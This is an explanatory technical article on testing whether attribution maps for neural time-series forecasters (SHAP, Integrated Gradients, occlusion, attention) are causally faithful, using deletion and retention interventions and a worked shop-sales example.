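# Testing whether the input regions highlighted by attribution methods causally affect time-series forecasts

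## What an attribution map claims about a forecast

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, from its past values. When a neural network makes the forecast, its users usually cannot see which past values the forecast depends on. Attribution methods try to show this by giving every past value a score. The scores form an attribution map, often drawn as a heatmap over the series, which marks the stretch that supposedly contributed most.

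Attribution maps have become easy to get. *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (Dai, Bader and Gysi, 2026) describes how Darts, a widely used open-source forecasting library, now produces them for time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series so that users can apply them to new ones without further training. The scores are SHAP values, which Dai and colleagues define as each input's contribution to moving the forecast away from an average forecast. This is a causal claim, and anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the marked values, running the model again and checking whether the forecast moves. Getting a trustworthy answer takes some care, starting with working out exactly what the map means.

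### The forecaster and the shape of its map

A forecaster is a trained model f that maps a window of past values to predictions of future values. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, write it as f: ℝ^(C×L) → ℝ^(C×H). The input, called the lookback window, contains L past time steps for each of C channels. Channels are separate series recorded together, such as temperature and humidity. The output covers the next H steps, called the horizon. Some forecasters predict only one target channel.

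One map can explain a classifier's output because a classifier gives one answer per series. A forecaster gives H numbers per channel, one for each step of the forecast horizon, and each may depend on different past values. For example, the forecast for the next hour may depend on the last hour, and the forecast for this time tomorrow on this time today. A complete attribution therefore needs a score for every combination of lag (how far back the input lies), horizon step, input channel and output channel. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains forecasters that predict 24 hours of temperature at Jena from 24 hours of 14 weather variables. Scoring each of the 336 input values for each of the 24 outputs gives 8,064 scores for one window.

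People often average attributions over the forecast horizon to get a map they can view, but the average can hide large changes from step to step. Zhao and colleagues ranked the weather variables by their cumulative importance up to each horizon step and found the step at which the ranking came close to its final order. This was step 16 of 24 for a recurrent network, step 17 for a small transformer, and step 2 for a linear model. On a series of oil temperatures from an electricity transformer, all three models settled by step 5. These are single training runs, so the exact steps mean little. Still, one map for the whole day would have hidden how much the ranking changed in the recurrent network and the transformer on the weather data.

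The shape of a lag-by-horizon map can also come from the attribution method. Li and colleagues measure how far a forecaster's internal representation shifts each time the window slides forward one step, then weight these shifts by a function that reaches further back for later horizon steps. The shifts are the same for every horizon step, so any difference between near and far horizons in such a map comes from the weighting function the designers chose and must be confirmed separately on the forecaster.

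A forecaster small enough to check by hand makes the later distinctions easier to follow. A shop's sales on eight consecutive days are 100, 102, 104, 103, 105, 80, 78 and 101, and the model forecasts day 9, so C = 1, L = 8 and H = 1. Days 6 and 7 are the weekend, when sales dip, and day 2 falls on the same weekday as day 9. The forecast is 0.7 times day 2's sales plus 0.3 times day 8's, which is 71.4 + 30.3 = 101.7. The model uses no other days.

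### How the main methods score inputs

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which one forecast value changes when one input changes slightly. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a survey covering both classifiers and forecasters, defines the importance of time step t as |∂f/∂xₜ|. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input. For the shop, the gradient is 0.7 for day 2, 0.3 for day 8 and zero for every other day, regardless of the sales figures. In a nonlinear network, the gradient describes the forecast's response only near the current input values, so an input whose influence has levelled off can have a gradient near zero even though removing it would change the forecast a great deal.

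Integrated Gradients looks further than the immediate neighbourhood. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ (a reference input, such as all zeros or the mean) to the actual input x. The score of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

and the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show with a two-input model how much depends on the baseline. The model multiplies its inputs, f = x₁x₂, and both inputs equal 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ gets nothing and x₂ gets 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither answer contains an error. They compare the prediction with different alternatives.

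Occlusion scores an input without computing derivatives. The analyst replaces the input with another value, runs the model again and takes the change in the forecast as the score. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, applied it to models that forecast household electricity use and drug-store sales, producing a table of scores by variable and lag for one horizon step at a time. They tried two replacement values, the variable's mean over the window and its mean over the whole series. They rejected zero because an input that already equals zero would always score zero.

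Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. In attribution, the players are the inputs. The calculation starts from a window filled entirely with replacement values and restores the real values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change from restoring it, taken over all possible orders. Computing this exactly requires the model's output for every subset of inputs, or 2³³⁶ subsets in the Jena case, so software estimates the value by averaging over a sample of orders.

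For a linear forecaster, the order makes no difference. The TempShap paper by Zhao and colleagues shows that in this case, if the payoff is the forecast itself, the Shapley value equals the gradient times the difference between the input and its baseline. Integrated Gradients and occlusion give the same numbers. With a baseline of zero, day 2 scores 71.4 and day 8 scores 30.3; with the window mean of 96.625 as the baseline, they score 3.76 and 1.31. But TempShap's default payoff is the negative squared error of the forecast against what later happened. A high score then means that an input made the forecast more accurate, not that it moved the forecast.

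Averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) explains a grocery-sales forecaster by revealing groups of inputs in one fixed order (for example the seasonal pattern, then the recent trend, then promotions) and crediting each group with the change it brings. The credits and the baseline prediction add up exactly to the forecast, but the order determines which group gets the credit for an interaction. In the product model above, starting from zeros, the input revealed last gets all the credit.

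*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask, which applies to both regression models and classifiers. It learns a mask that gives every input a number between 0 and 1. An input at 1 keeps its value, an input at 0 is replaced by a local average, such as a moving average of the neighbouring time steps, and an input in between gets a blend of the two. An optimiser searches for a mask that keeps the model's output close to the original while leaving only a set fraction of the inputs near 1. A high score therefore means that the input belongs to a small set that is enough to reproduce the output.

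Attention weights require no extra computation, because transformer networks already use them to set the proportions in which they mix information from different positions. It is doubtful, however, that these weights measure importance. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite earlier work by Jain and Wallace in which large changes to the attention weights left the predictions unaffected. For forecasting models, *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) compares attention maps by eye and reports that those of PatchTST roughly pick out the important time points, while those of iTransformer fail to on a synthetic series. The failure is unsurprising, since iTransformer computes attention between channels, not time steps.

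Because so many definitions are in use, the maps often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods, on tasks other than forecasting, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Inspecting the maps more closely cannot show which one describes the model.

### The claim as an intervention on a fixed model

There is an assertion behind the maps that one can test without knowing how a map came about. Keep the trained model exactly as it is. Choose a region R of the lookback window, meaning some time steps in some channels, set it to replacement values r and leave everything else alone. The effect on the forecast at horizon step h is

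Δ(h) = f(x with R set to r)ₕ − f(x)ₕ.

If a map highlights region R, changing R should change the forecast by a large amount, and by more than changing regions with low scores. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution map reflects what the model computes, and interventions of this kind are the most direct way to measure it. Unlike a trial in medicine or economics, this experiment can run the same window through the same model twice, with and without the change, so nothing else differs between the two runs.

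In the shop example, setting day 2 to zero moves the forecast by −71.4, while setting it to the window mean of 96.625 moves the forecast by −3.76. If sales on that weekday averaged 101.5 in earlier weeks, replacing day 2 with that average moves the forecast by −0.35. Changing day 6 in any of these ways does not move the forecast. A claim that day 2 matters therefore needs to state the comparison, because day 2 matters a great deal compared with a day without sales but hardly at all compared with a normal day of the same kind.

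The choice of replacement value can even reverse the ranking of the two days. With zero or the window mean, replacing day 2 changes the forecast more than replacing day 8. Repeating the previous day's value, a common way to fill gaps in a series, gives the opposite result. Day 2 becomes 100 and the forecast changes by −1.4, while day 8 becomes 78, the low Sunday figure, and the forecast changes by −6.9. Day 8 then appears more important, although its weight in the formula is less than half that of day 2.

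*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition of a faithful attribution, which was written for language models but also applies to forecasting models. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a given model, family of interventions and tolerance, and its scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. The definition also requires that the model's training covered inputs altered in this way. This condition hardly matters for the shop's two-term formula, but a neural network that was never trained on an ordinary weekday with zero sales may respond arbitrarily to a window containing one, because that input is out of distribution.

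Choosing the replacement value to change the forecasts as little as possible causes a different problem. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) introduces KARMA, a method that looks for the shortest recent stretch of input a forecaster needs. KARMA keeps the last K steps, replaces the older ones with a baseline, and selects the baseline that changes the forecasts least on average. If that change stays below a threshold, Tunyi calls the model "provably insensitive" to everything older. For a Beijing air-quality forecaster with a 24-step window, keeping only the last four steps met the threshold.

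That conclusion is too strong, because the procedure shows only that one particular replacement has little effect on the forecast. In the shop example, replacing day 2's sales with 101.5 while keeping day 8's moves the forecast by 0.35, so a threshold of 0.5 would declare day 2 irrelevant even though its weight is 0.7. KARMA averages over many windows, so it would make this exact mistake only on a series whose values at that lag barely vary from one window to the next, but the gap in the argument remains.

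### Claims about the data, the world and the reader

A region can hold information about the future that the model does not use. Granger causality is a standard notion that describes the data alone and does not depend on any particular trained model. A series X Granger-causes Y if past values of X improve the forecast of Y beyond what past values of Y achieve. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives a minimal example of information that a model does not use. In a window of two steps, the second value depends on the first, x₂ = δx₁ + noise, and a toy forecaster outputs βx₂. The first value helps to predict that output because it helps to predict x₂, yet intervening on x₁ alone does not change the forecast. Similarly, the shop's sales on days 1, 3, 4 and 5 would each make a decent guess at day 9, but none of them appears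 in the formula.

In a harder case from the same preprint, its criterion and the intervention lead to different conclusions. Let x₂ equal δx₁ exactly. One forecaster outputs βx₂ and a second outputs βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The two agree on every input that can occur, because the term in brackets is always zero on real data. With β = γ = 1, δ = 2 and the window (10, 20), both forecast 20. If the first value is set to zero, the first model still forecasts 20 but the second forecasts 40. Under the preprint's criterion, models that agree on the data must receive the same attribution, so any score for x₁ in the second model is an error. All eight methods tested in the preprint, four based on perturbation and four on gradients, made this error.

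Those scores are right by the standard of intervention, because the second model's formula does contain x₁. How a model behaves on inputs that never occur might not matter to someone who only wants to understand routine forecasts, but it should matter to someone worried about a faulty sensor, since a fault would make x₁ and x₂ diverge.

Showing that an input affects the future itself, and not only the forecast, requires evidence about the process that generates the series. The shop's model gives day 2 a high weight because customers' weekly habits produce the sales of both day 2 and day 9. If a failed delivery had halved sales on day 2, the forecast for day 9 would have dropped by 35.7, but customers would have come back as usual. Kechyn makes the same distinction for the grocery forecaster, where a large score for promotions means that the model relies on the promotion channel but does not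 establish whether promotions raise sales. Tunyi likewise treats the effects of fixing past inputs as properties of the simplified model that KARMA fits to the forecaster, not of the process that generated the data.

A map can look sensible to someone who knows the field and still misdescribe the model. A shopkeeper shown the eight days might well approve of a map that highlights the weekend dip, the one striking feature of the series, even though the model gives it no weight. In the grocery study, an expert would expect promotions to stand out. Among 40 series with a fair mix of promotion and ordinary days, Kechyn found that the median ratio of attribution on promotion days to that on other days was 1.02, and that only about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2. If those scores are right, a map that highlighted every promotion would have looked sensible to an expert but misdescribed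 the model for most products.

Smoothness can similarly make a map look better than it is. Li and colleagues compare their map for a weather forecasting model with one from TimeSHAP, a Shapley-based method, and note that theirs is far less fragmented and so easier to read. They rightly treat this only as a difference in readability. Part of the smoothness comes from the weighting function.

### Necessity and sufficiency

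An analyst can test a highlighted region by replacing only that region or only the rest of the input window. The region is necessary for the forecast if the first replacement changes the forecast by more than a chosen tolerance, and sufficient if the second changes it by no more than that tolerance.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) gives the strictest definition of sufficiency, for predictive models in general. A set S of inputs is sufficient for a prediction if fixing S at its actual values keeps the output the same whatever values the other inputs take: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every possible z. In the shop example, days 2 and 8 together meet this standard, and no smaller set does. For a neural network with real-valued inputs, no finite number of trials can establish that a set meets it. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes looser, probabilistic definitions.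 The sufficiency of a factor x for an outcome y is P(y|x), how often the outcome holds when the factor is present. Its necessity is P(x|y), how often the factor is present when the outcome holds.

When removed days are filled with a specific value, necessity and sufficiency depend on that value, as the effect itself does. With a tolerance of 2 and the window mean as the replacement, removing day 2 lowers the forecast by 3.76, and keeping only day 2 gives 100.39, which is 1.31 below the original forecast. Day 2 is therefore both necessary and sufficient, while day 8 is neither. With the same tolerance and zero as the replacement, removing day 2 lowers the forecast by 71.4 and removing day 8 lowers it by 30.3, so both days are necessary, but neither is sufficient.

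When inputs are redundant, the two properties diverge, and no choice of replacement value fixes this. In a synthetic test for TempShap, Zhao and colleagues built a target from one hidden signal and gave the forecaster two equally noisy copies of that signal as separate channels. Removing either copy did limited damage because the other was still there. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, the losses in accuracy from removing each one alone added up to only about 50% of the loss from removing both. The Shapley values for the pair, which also include the effect of removing one copy when the other is already missing, added up to about 104% of that loss. At a correlation of 0.20, the difference between the two methods was within the noise.

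Interactions produce the opposite error. In the product model x₁x₂, with zero as the replacement value, removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, because both inputs are necessary and neither is sufficient. The effects of the two single removals therefore add up to 2.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) works out conditions under which sufficiency and necessity agree or diverge, and finds that many common attribution methods fail to identify either kind of input reliably. A test of a forecast's attribution map therefore has to match the kind of input the map was built to find. Occlusion scores are meant to identify necessary inputs, while Dynamask is meant to find a small sufficient set. If two channels are nearly identical, Dynamask may correctly keep one and discard the other, and deleting the channel it kept would then barely change the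 forecast.

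## Checks that leave the input unchanged

People often defend an attribution map with checks that leave the input series unchanged. They may check whether the highlights fall on a recognisable event, whether several methods give similar maps, whether the map is stable, or whether it changes when the network's weights are randomised. These checks take little effort and can expose some faulty maps, but none measures how the forecast responds when the highlighted values change.

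### Highlights on a peak or a known event

Experts tend to trust a map that highlights something they recognise. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a forecast by Aurora, a weather foundation model, of humidity over Zurich at about 1,500 metres above sea level. The method gave positive scores to temperatures southeast of the city and negative scores to an area near Lyon. For later forecast steps, stronger scores appeared over western France and northern Spain, which were upwind of Zurich. The pattern makes meteorological sense, but Koprolin and colleagues caution that a visual match with the temperature field is not sufficient evidence for a physical mechanism. The match is also weak evidence of what Aurora used, since upwind air would look relevant to a meteorologist whether or not the model used it.

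Some methods also give high scores to extreme values because of how the scores are calculated. Integrated Gradients scores grow with an input's distance from the baseline, so an extreme value scores highly even when the model responds to it no more strongly than to any other. Suppose the shop's forecaster averaged all eight days. With the window mean as the baseline, the two weekend days would score −2.1 and −2.3, and no other day would score above 1.05. Those scores are correct for that comparison, because replacing Sunday's sales with the mean would raise the forecast by 2.3. But the weekend days stand out because their sales were low, and the model weights every day equally.

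In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) found a related problem with a classifier that detects anomalies in time series. They trained a copy of the classifier on shuffled labels, so it could only memorise its training data. On a series with one anomalous spike, Integrated Gradients still highlighted the spike. A highlight in the right place therefore does not show that the classifier has learned what an anomaly is.

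### Attention and the timing of a demand peak

A highlight that misses the event can be more informative, provided the researchers state what it should coincide with. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) does so for a model that forecasts Panama's electricity demand over the next 24 hours. The model turns the past 168 hours of demand into an image, which a vision transformer condenses into a single vector. Through cross-attention, that vector draws on 24 further inputs, one for each hour of the coming day, with weights that add up to one. Each hourly input holds 12 weather values and three calendar values but no demand. The weather values are historical records, so the model receives the coming day's actual weather rather than a forecast. The hour with the largest weight does not necessarily explain when the forecast peaks.

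The test covered 31 daily windows in January 2019. The forecast had a median error of 0 hours in timing the peak and matched the exact hour in 51.6% of windows. The attention maximum had a median error of 5 hours and never matched the exact hour. The forecast was closer to the observed peak in 27 windows, the attention maximum was closer in two, and the two tied in the remaining two.

The position of the largest weight can be unstable when the profile is nearly flat, so Akamatsu and Yamanaka also added up the attention within an hour either side of each peak and divided it by the amount equal weights would give. The ratio was 1.16 around the observed peak and 1.11 around the forecast's own peak. Away from the edges of the day, a ratio of 1.11 means that three hours received about 13.9% of the attention instead of 12.5%. The ratio was 1.14 around the peak hour of the same day a week earlier,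 so attention was no more concentrated around the model's own peak than around the peak suggested by the usual weekly pattern.

The profile was not random, however. Its average correlation with the mean profile across windows was 0.83. Akamatsu and Yamanaka trained the model three times from different random starting points and compared the runs on the 30 windows they had in common:

| Training run | Median error of forecast peak | Median error of attention maximum | Windows in which the forecast / attention was closer | Consistency across windows |
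|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 h | 4.5 h | 26 / 2 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 h | 6.0 h | 25 / 2 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0 h | 1.0 h | 22 / 2 | 0.89 |

The forecast was more accurate than the attention maximum every time, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the run. In run 2, the attention maximum was typically only an hour off. Across the three runs, the ratio around the observed peak ranged from 1.12 to 1.56.

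These results refute the idea that the most-attended hour is the hour when the forecast peaks, but they do not show that attention has no effect on the forecast. The attention step's output vector feeds all 24 outputs, so the weight on 3 p.m. has no special connection to the forecast for 3 p.m. Midday weather may help to predict demand in the evening or the level of demand for the whole day. It is also possible that the attention step contributes nothing to the timing of the peak. Repeating last week's demand gave the same median error and the same rate of exact hits as the forecaster, so the demand history alone might determine the peak hour. Akamatsu and Yamanaka note that a separate intervention would be needed to determine how much weather and demand history each contribute.

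They changed the input in one additional experiment, replacing all 12 weather values with their training averages in the fixed model. The attention profile became nearly uniform, and the ratio around the observed peak fell from 1.16 to 1.00. This rules out a fixed preference for certain hours. However, they note that the experiment "is not a causal intervention" and that average weather in every hour may be unlike the training data. The experiment also tracked the attention weights, not the forecast, so it shows what the attention responds to but not whether the forecast depends on it.

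### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention weights explain predictions began in language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither held consistently. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.44 for film reviews and 0.07 for one class of newsgroup posts. Shuffling the attention weights across the words often barely changed the output. Jain and Wallace also used an optimiser to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by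 no more than 0.01. In many cases, the weights it found were almost as different as the measure allows. The main exception was a model that labels patients as diabetic from hospital notes. When it had made a positive diagnosis, altering the attention did change the output, and Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telltale words determined those diagnoses.

The correlations with gradients were much higher, between about 0.6 and 0.8, for simpler text classifiers that process each word separately. A recurrent network mixes information from other words into every position, so a large weight on a position is not necessarily a large weight on the word there. The same applies to forecasters whose earlier layers mix time steps.

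Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but dispute the rest of their argument. A network learns its attention together with its other parts, whereas Jain and Wallace choose new weights separately for each text. The film reviews average 179 words and the classifier reduces each one to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same number. They also argue that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

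To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole rival networks to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the rivals' attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested was possible. They then passed the attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.753 with the original network's weights, 0.503 with a rival network's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained useful information about the words. But on a second medical task, the rival weights worked just as well.

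They also retrained the original network with its attention fixed at equal weights. On one news task, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The network did not need attention for that task, so the task could not help decide the question. This control would be worth running on a forecaster before interpreting its attention map.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they concede that the rival networks are a reason for caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. Someone who wants to know which inputs move a forecast needs a faithful explanation, so for this purpose the concession matters more than the rebuttal. Evidence from removing words also supports the concession. In experiments by Serrano and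 Smith, summarised in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), attention multiplied by its gradient was better than attention alone at identifying the words the classifier's decision depended on.

Forecasting papers now also disagree about whether built-in explanations, such as attention weights, are faithful. *CVTA* (2026) presents a forecaster for irregularly sampled series and tests its attention by setting the weights of the three most-attended or three least-attended variables to zero and rescaling the others. Masking the least-attended variables had almost no effect on the error, and the paper concludes that the attention is faithful. That small effect is nearly guaranteed, because removing the smallest weights hardly changes a weighted average. The test also masks only one of the model's attention branches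 at a time, so it does not show what would happen if a variable itself changed. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report poor faithfulness for the built-in explanations of existing interpretable forecasters.

### Agreement between methods

Mercier and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on convolutional classifiers for six time-series datasets, using 100 test series from each. They measured how well the methods' scores and rankings correlated and how much their top 10% of points overlapped. Most methods agreed closely, except for Dynamask and KernelShap, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.

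KernelShap's disagreement with the other methods did not make it wrong. On a dataset of pen movements, Mercier and colleagues started from a series of zeros and restored the real values in order of their attribution scores. KernelShap and feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time, each needed 15% of the points to recover 90% of the original predictions. The plain gradient, which agreed more closely with the other methods, needed 34%.

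Methods that agree also shouldn't each be counted as a separate piece of evidence. Feature ablation and feature permutation produced nearly identical maps, and their scores for noise sensitivity and smoothness matched to the last digit on every dataset. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), a study of language models, uses agreement as a proxy for faithfulness but warns that some methods may correlate because of how they are designed. On a linear formula like the shop's, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values always agree if they share a baseline, so their agreement there adds no evidence.

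Agreement between methods can rule out a quirk of one method. Koprolin and colleagues check for this by comparing the Zurich map with one from RISE, which masks random parts of the input and records the change in the output. Similar highlights make it less likely that the Zurich map is an artefact of the path that Integrated Gradients follows from its baseline. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares explanations of credit-risk and weather classifiers, goes further and calls agreement "a practical indicator of explanation robustness", but that holds only if the methods do not share a weakness.

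Disagreement between attribution methods is just as hard to interpret. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to differences in how methods divide up interactions between inputs and how they treat correlated inputs. Two methods can therefore disagree because they measure different things about the same model, and both can be correct.

### Stability

It is sensible to run a sampling-based method twice on the same window, because if the two maps differ, at least one is mostly noise. But a perfectly repeatable map can still be wrong. People call repeatable maps "stable", but they also use that word for several other properties.

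Within each training run, the Panama attention profile was stable from window to window but was a poor guide to the forecast's peak. Attributions that differ between models are not necessarily wrong. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but receive different attributions, though it does not focus on forecasters. If two models reach the same prediction in different ways, faithful attributions should differ.

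An attribution method can also easily be stable under small amounts of noise for the wrong reason. In their comparison, Mercier and colleagues found that Dynamask's maps did not change on any of the six datasets, and they explained this by the method pushing every score towards 0 or 1. This also makes the inputs hard to rank. On three of the six datasets, Dynamask needed more points than any other method to recover 90% of the predictions.

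Li and colleagues measure the stability of the forecaster's internal representation separately from faithfulness. Their results support this separation. On ETTh1, a series of measurements from an electricity transformer, the representation was by far the most sensitive to disturbance, yet their maps passed the faithfulness test most often there. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator*, use "stability" in almost the opposite sense. They overwrite the highlighted points in a time-series classifier's input and give the attribution method a better score if its map then changes along with the prediction.

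### Randomizing the network's weights

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers erases what it learned, so if the attribution map stays the same, it cannot be describing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) turned this into a test for image classifiers. One version randomizes the layers cumulatively until no trained weights remain, and another randomizes each layer separately. Both compare the new map with the original.

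Mercier and colleagues ran the test on their pen-movement classifier. Randomizing the upper layers cut the rank correlation with the original map by 0.5 or more for every method except Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network. Its maps stayed close to the original until the lower layers were randomized too, which suggests that they depend mainly on the first few layers. The researchers also trained the network on shuffled labels. The new maps had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.2 with the originals, so the maps did not depend only on the shape of the data.

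Failing the test is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original experiments discarded the signs of the scores, which may have distorted the results for methods whose signs carry meaning. It also notes that some failures seem to depend on the choice of task. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies the layer-by-layer version to time-series networks, advises against using this test alone to compare methods.

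Passing the test proves even less. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient, and Koprolin and colleagues say the same of their checks on Aurora, where randomizing the whole model removed the structure from the maps. Suppose a software bug swapped the scores of days 2 and 3 in the shop's map. The map would still change with the weights as the correct one does, but it would highlight a day that has no effect on the forecast.

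Methods that replace inputs and rerun the model pass this test especially easily. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that they pass reliably on image classifiers and on a model trained on wine-quality data. But they would pass with almost any replacement value. Replacing the shop's days with the window mean gives the opposite ranking to replacing them with the previous day's sales. Both maps depend on the weights, so the shopkeeper cannot use the test to choose between them.

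## Deleting or keeping the highlighted region in a fixed forecaster

There are two main ways to intervene on a fixed forecaster's input. A deletion test replaces the highlighted region and measures how much the forecast changes. A retention test keeps the highlighted region, replaces everything else, and measures how closely the new forecast matches the original.

### The deletion curve

Most deletion tests use the whole ranking of inputs instead of committing to one region:

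1. Freeze the trained model and record its forecast f(x) for one window.
2. Rank the window's N input values by their attribution scores, from highest to lowest.
3. Replace the top k values and leave the others as they are. Call the altered window x₋ₖ.
4. Run the model on x₋ₖ and record the change in the forecast at each horizon step h.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for larger values of k.
6. Repeat the whole test with a random ranking and with the reversed ranking, and then on many other windows.

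The changes plotted against k form a deletion curve. With a good ranking, most of the change comes in the first few deletions. With the reversed ranking, which deletes the least relevant values first, the curve should stay flat until near the end. The random ranking is necessary because deleting enough of the window changes almost any forecast, so a large change means little unless it is compared with the effect of deleting the same number of values at random. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), which tests a classifier, uses both the reversed and random rankings and ranks the inputs only once per series. Ranking them again after each deletion would test new maps of the altered windows instead of the original map.

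Ozyegen and colleagues turned the curve into two scores for forecasters. The area over the perturbation curve for regression (AOPCR) is the average change over the first K deletions:

AOPCRₕ = (1/K) Σₖ₌₁ᴷ [f(x)ₕ − f(x₋ₖ)ₕ].

The overall AOPCR is the average of this over all H horizon steps.

The shop's forecast depends only on days 2 and 8. With the window mean as the replacement value, deleting day 2 lowers the forecast by 3.7625, and deleting day 8 as well brings the total change to 5.075. For K = 2, a map that ranks day 2 first and day 8 second scores (3.7625 + 5.075)/2 = 4.42. The reverse order scores (1.3125 + 5.075)/2 = 3.19. Both orders end with the same two days deleted, so their scores differ only because of the first deletion. A map that ranked the two weekend days highest would score zero.

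The ablation percentage threshold (APT) is the share of inputs that must go before the forecast moves by a set proportion α. For a fall in the forecast,

APTₕ = min { k/N : f(x₋ₖ)ₕ < (1 − α) f(x)ₕ },

and for a rise, the condition becomes f(x₋ₖ)ₕ > (1 + α) f(x)ₕ. A lower APT is better. With α = 3%, deleting day 2 alone is enough for the shop, so the order 2, 8 has an APT of 1/8, or 12.5%. The order 8, 2 needs both deletions and has an APT of 25%. With α = 10%, the two orders tie at the worst possible value of 100%, because even replacing all eight days lowers the forecast by only 5%.

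A proportional threshold also depends on the scale's zero point. A temperature forecast that moves from 10 to 12 degrees Celsius has risen by 20%, but the same change in kelvin is less than 1%.

In their 2020 experiments, Ozyegen and colleagues used K = 10 and α = 10%. They replaced each deleted value with random draws from the same variable's distribution and averaged the results. They scaled the target to between 0 and 1. The figures below are for household electricity use when the inputs with the largest positive scores are deleted first. Occlusion appears twice because they computed its scores with two replacement values.

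| Ranking | AOPCR, recurrent network | APT, recurrent network | AOPCR, boosted trees | APT, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 52.3% | 0.000 | 72.5% |
| Occlusion, whole-series mean | 0.086 | 13.0% | 0.063 | 47.7% |
| Occlusion, window mean | 0.069 | 13.2% | 0.049 | 52.4% |
| SHAP | 0.114 | 14.1% | 0.071 | 34.8% |

SHAP scored best on both measures for the boosted trees. For the recurrent network, it had the best AOPCR but a slightly worse APT than occlusion. The scores can disagree because they cover different parts of the ranking. Each window held about 1,000 input values, so AOPCR covered the top 1%, while an APT of 13% means deleting about 130 values. Occlusion with the whole-series mean beat occlusion with the window mean throughout, so Ozyegen and colleagues recommend it. But the test may favour the whole-series mean, because random draws from a variable's overall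 distribution centre on its overall mean.

They also tested a simple feedforward network that forecast poorly. On the electricity data, its APT under random deletion was 99.1%, so replacing nearly the whole window seldom moved its forecast by 10%. An attribution map of such a model can score badly because the forecast barely responds to any input.

### Keeping only the highlighted region

Let x₊ₖ be the window that keeps the top k values and replaces all the others, and let D be the size of the change when everything is replaced, |f(x) − f(x₋ₙ)| with n = N. Two scores then describe a region of size k at a given horizon step:

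comprehensiveness = |f(x) − f(x₋ₖ)| / D

sufficiency error = |f(x) − f(x₊ₖ)| / D

A good region has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency error. In the shop example, deleting day 2 gives a comprehensiveness of 3.7625/5.075 = 0.74, and keeping only day 2 gives a sufficiency error of 1.3125/5.075 = 0.26.

Dividing by D makes it easier to compare models whose outputs have different scales. *Sea-Net* (2026) shows that, for time-series classifiers, a model with larger output values gets larger raw deletion scores regardless of how good its ranking is. But D can be close to zero. If the shop's forecaster averaged all eight days, replacing every day with the window mean would not change the forecast, so D would be zero and both scores would be undefined. When D is zero or close to it, it is better to report the change in units of sales.

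The shop's two scores add up to 1 because its formula has no interactions and both effects have the same sign, so the retention test adds nothing to the deletion test. Suppose instead that a model outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, and that deleted inputs are replaced with zeros. Deleting either input leaves the output unchanged, and so does keeping only one, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency error are both 0. If the model multiplies the two inputs instead, both scores are 1. Judged by the deletion test alone, each input would seem irrelevant in the first model and all-important in the second.

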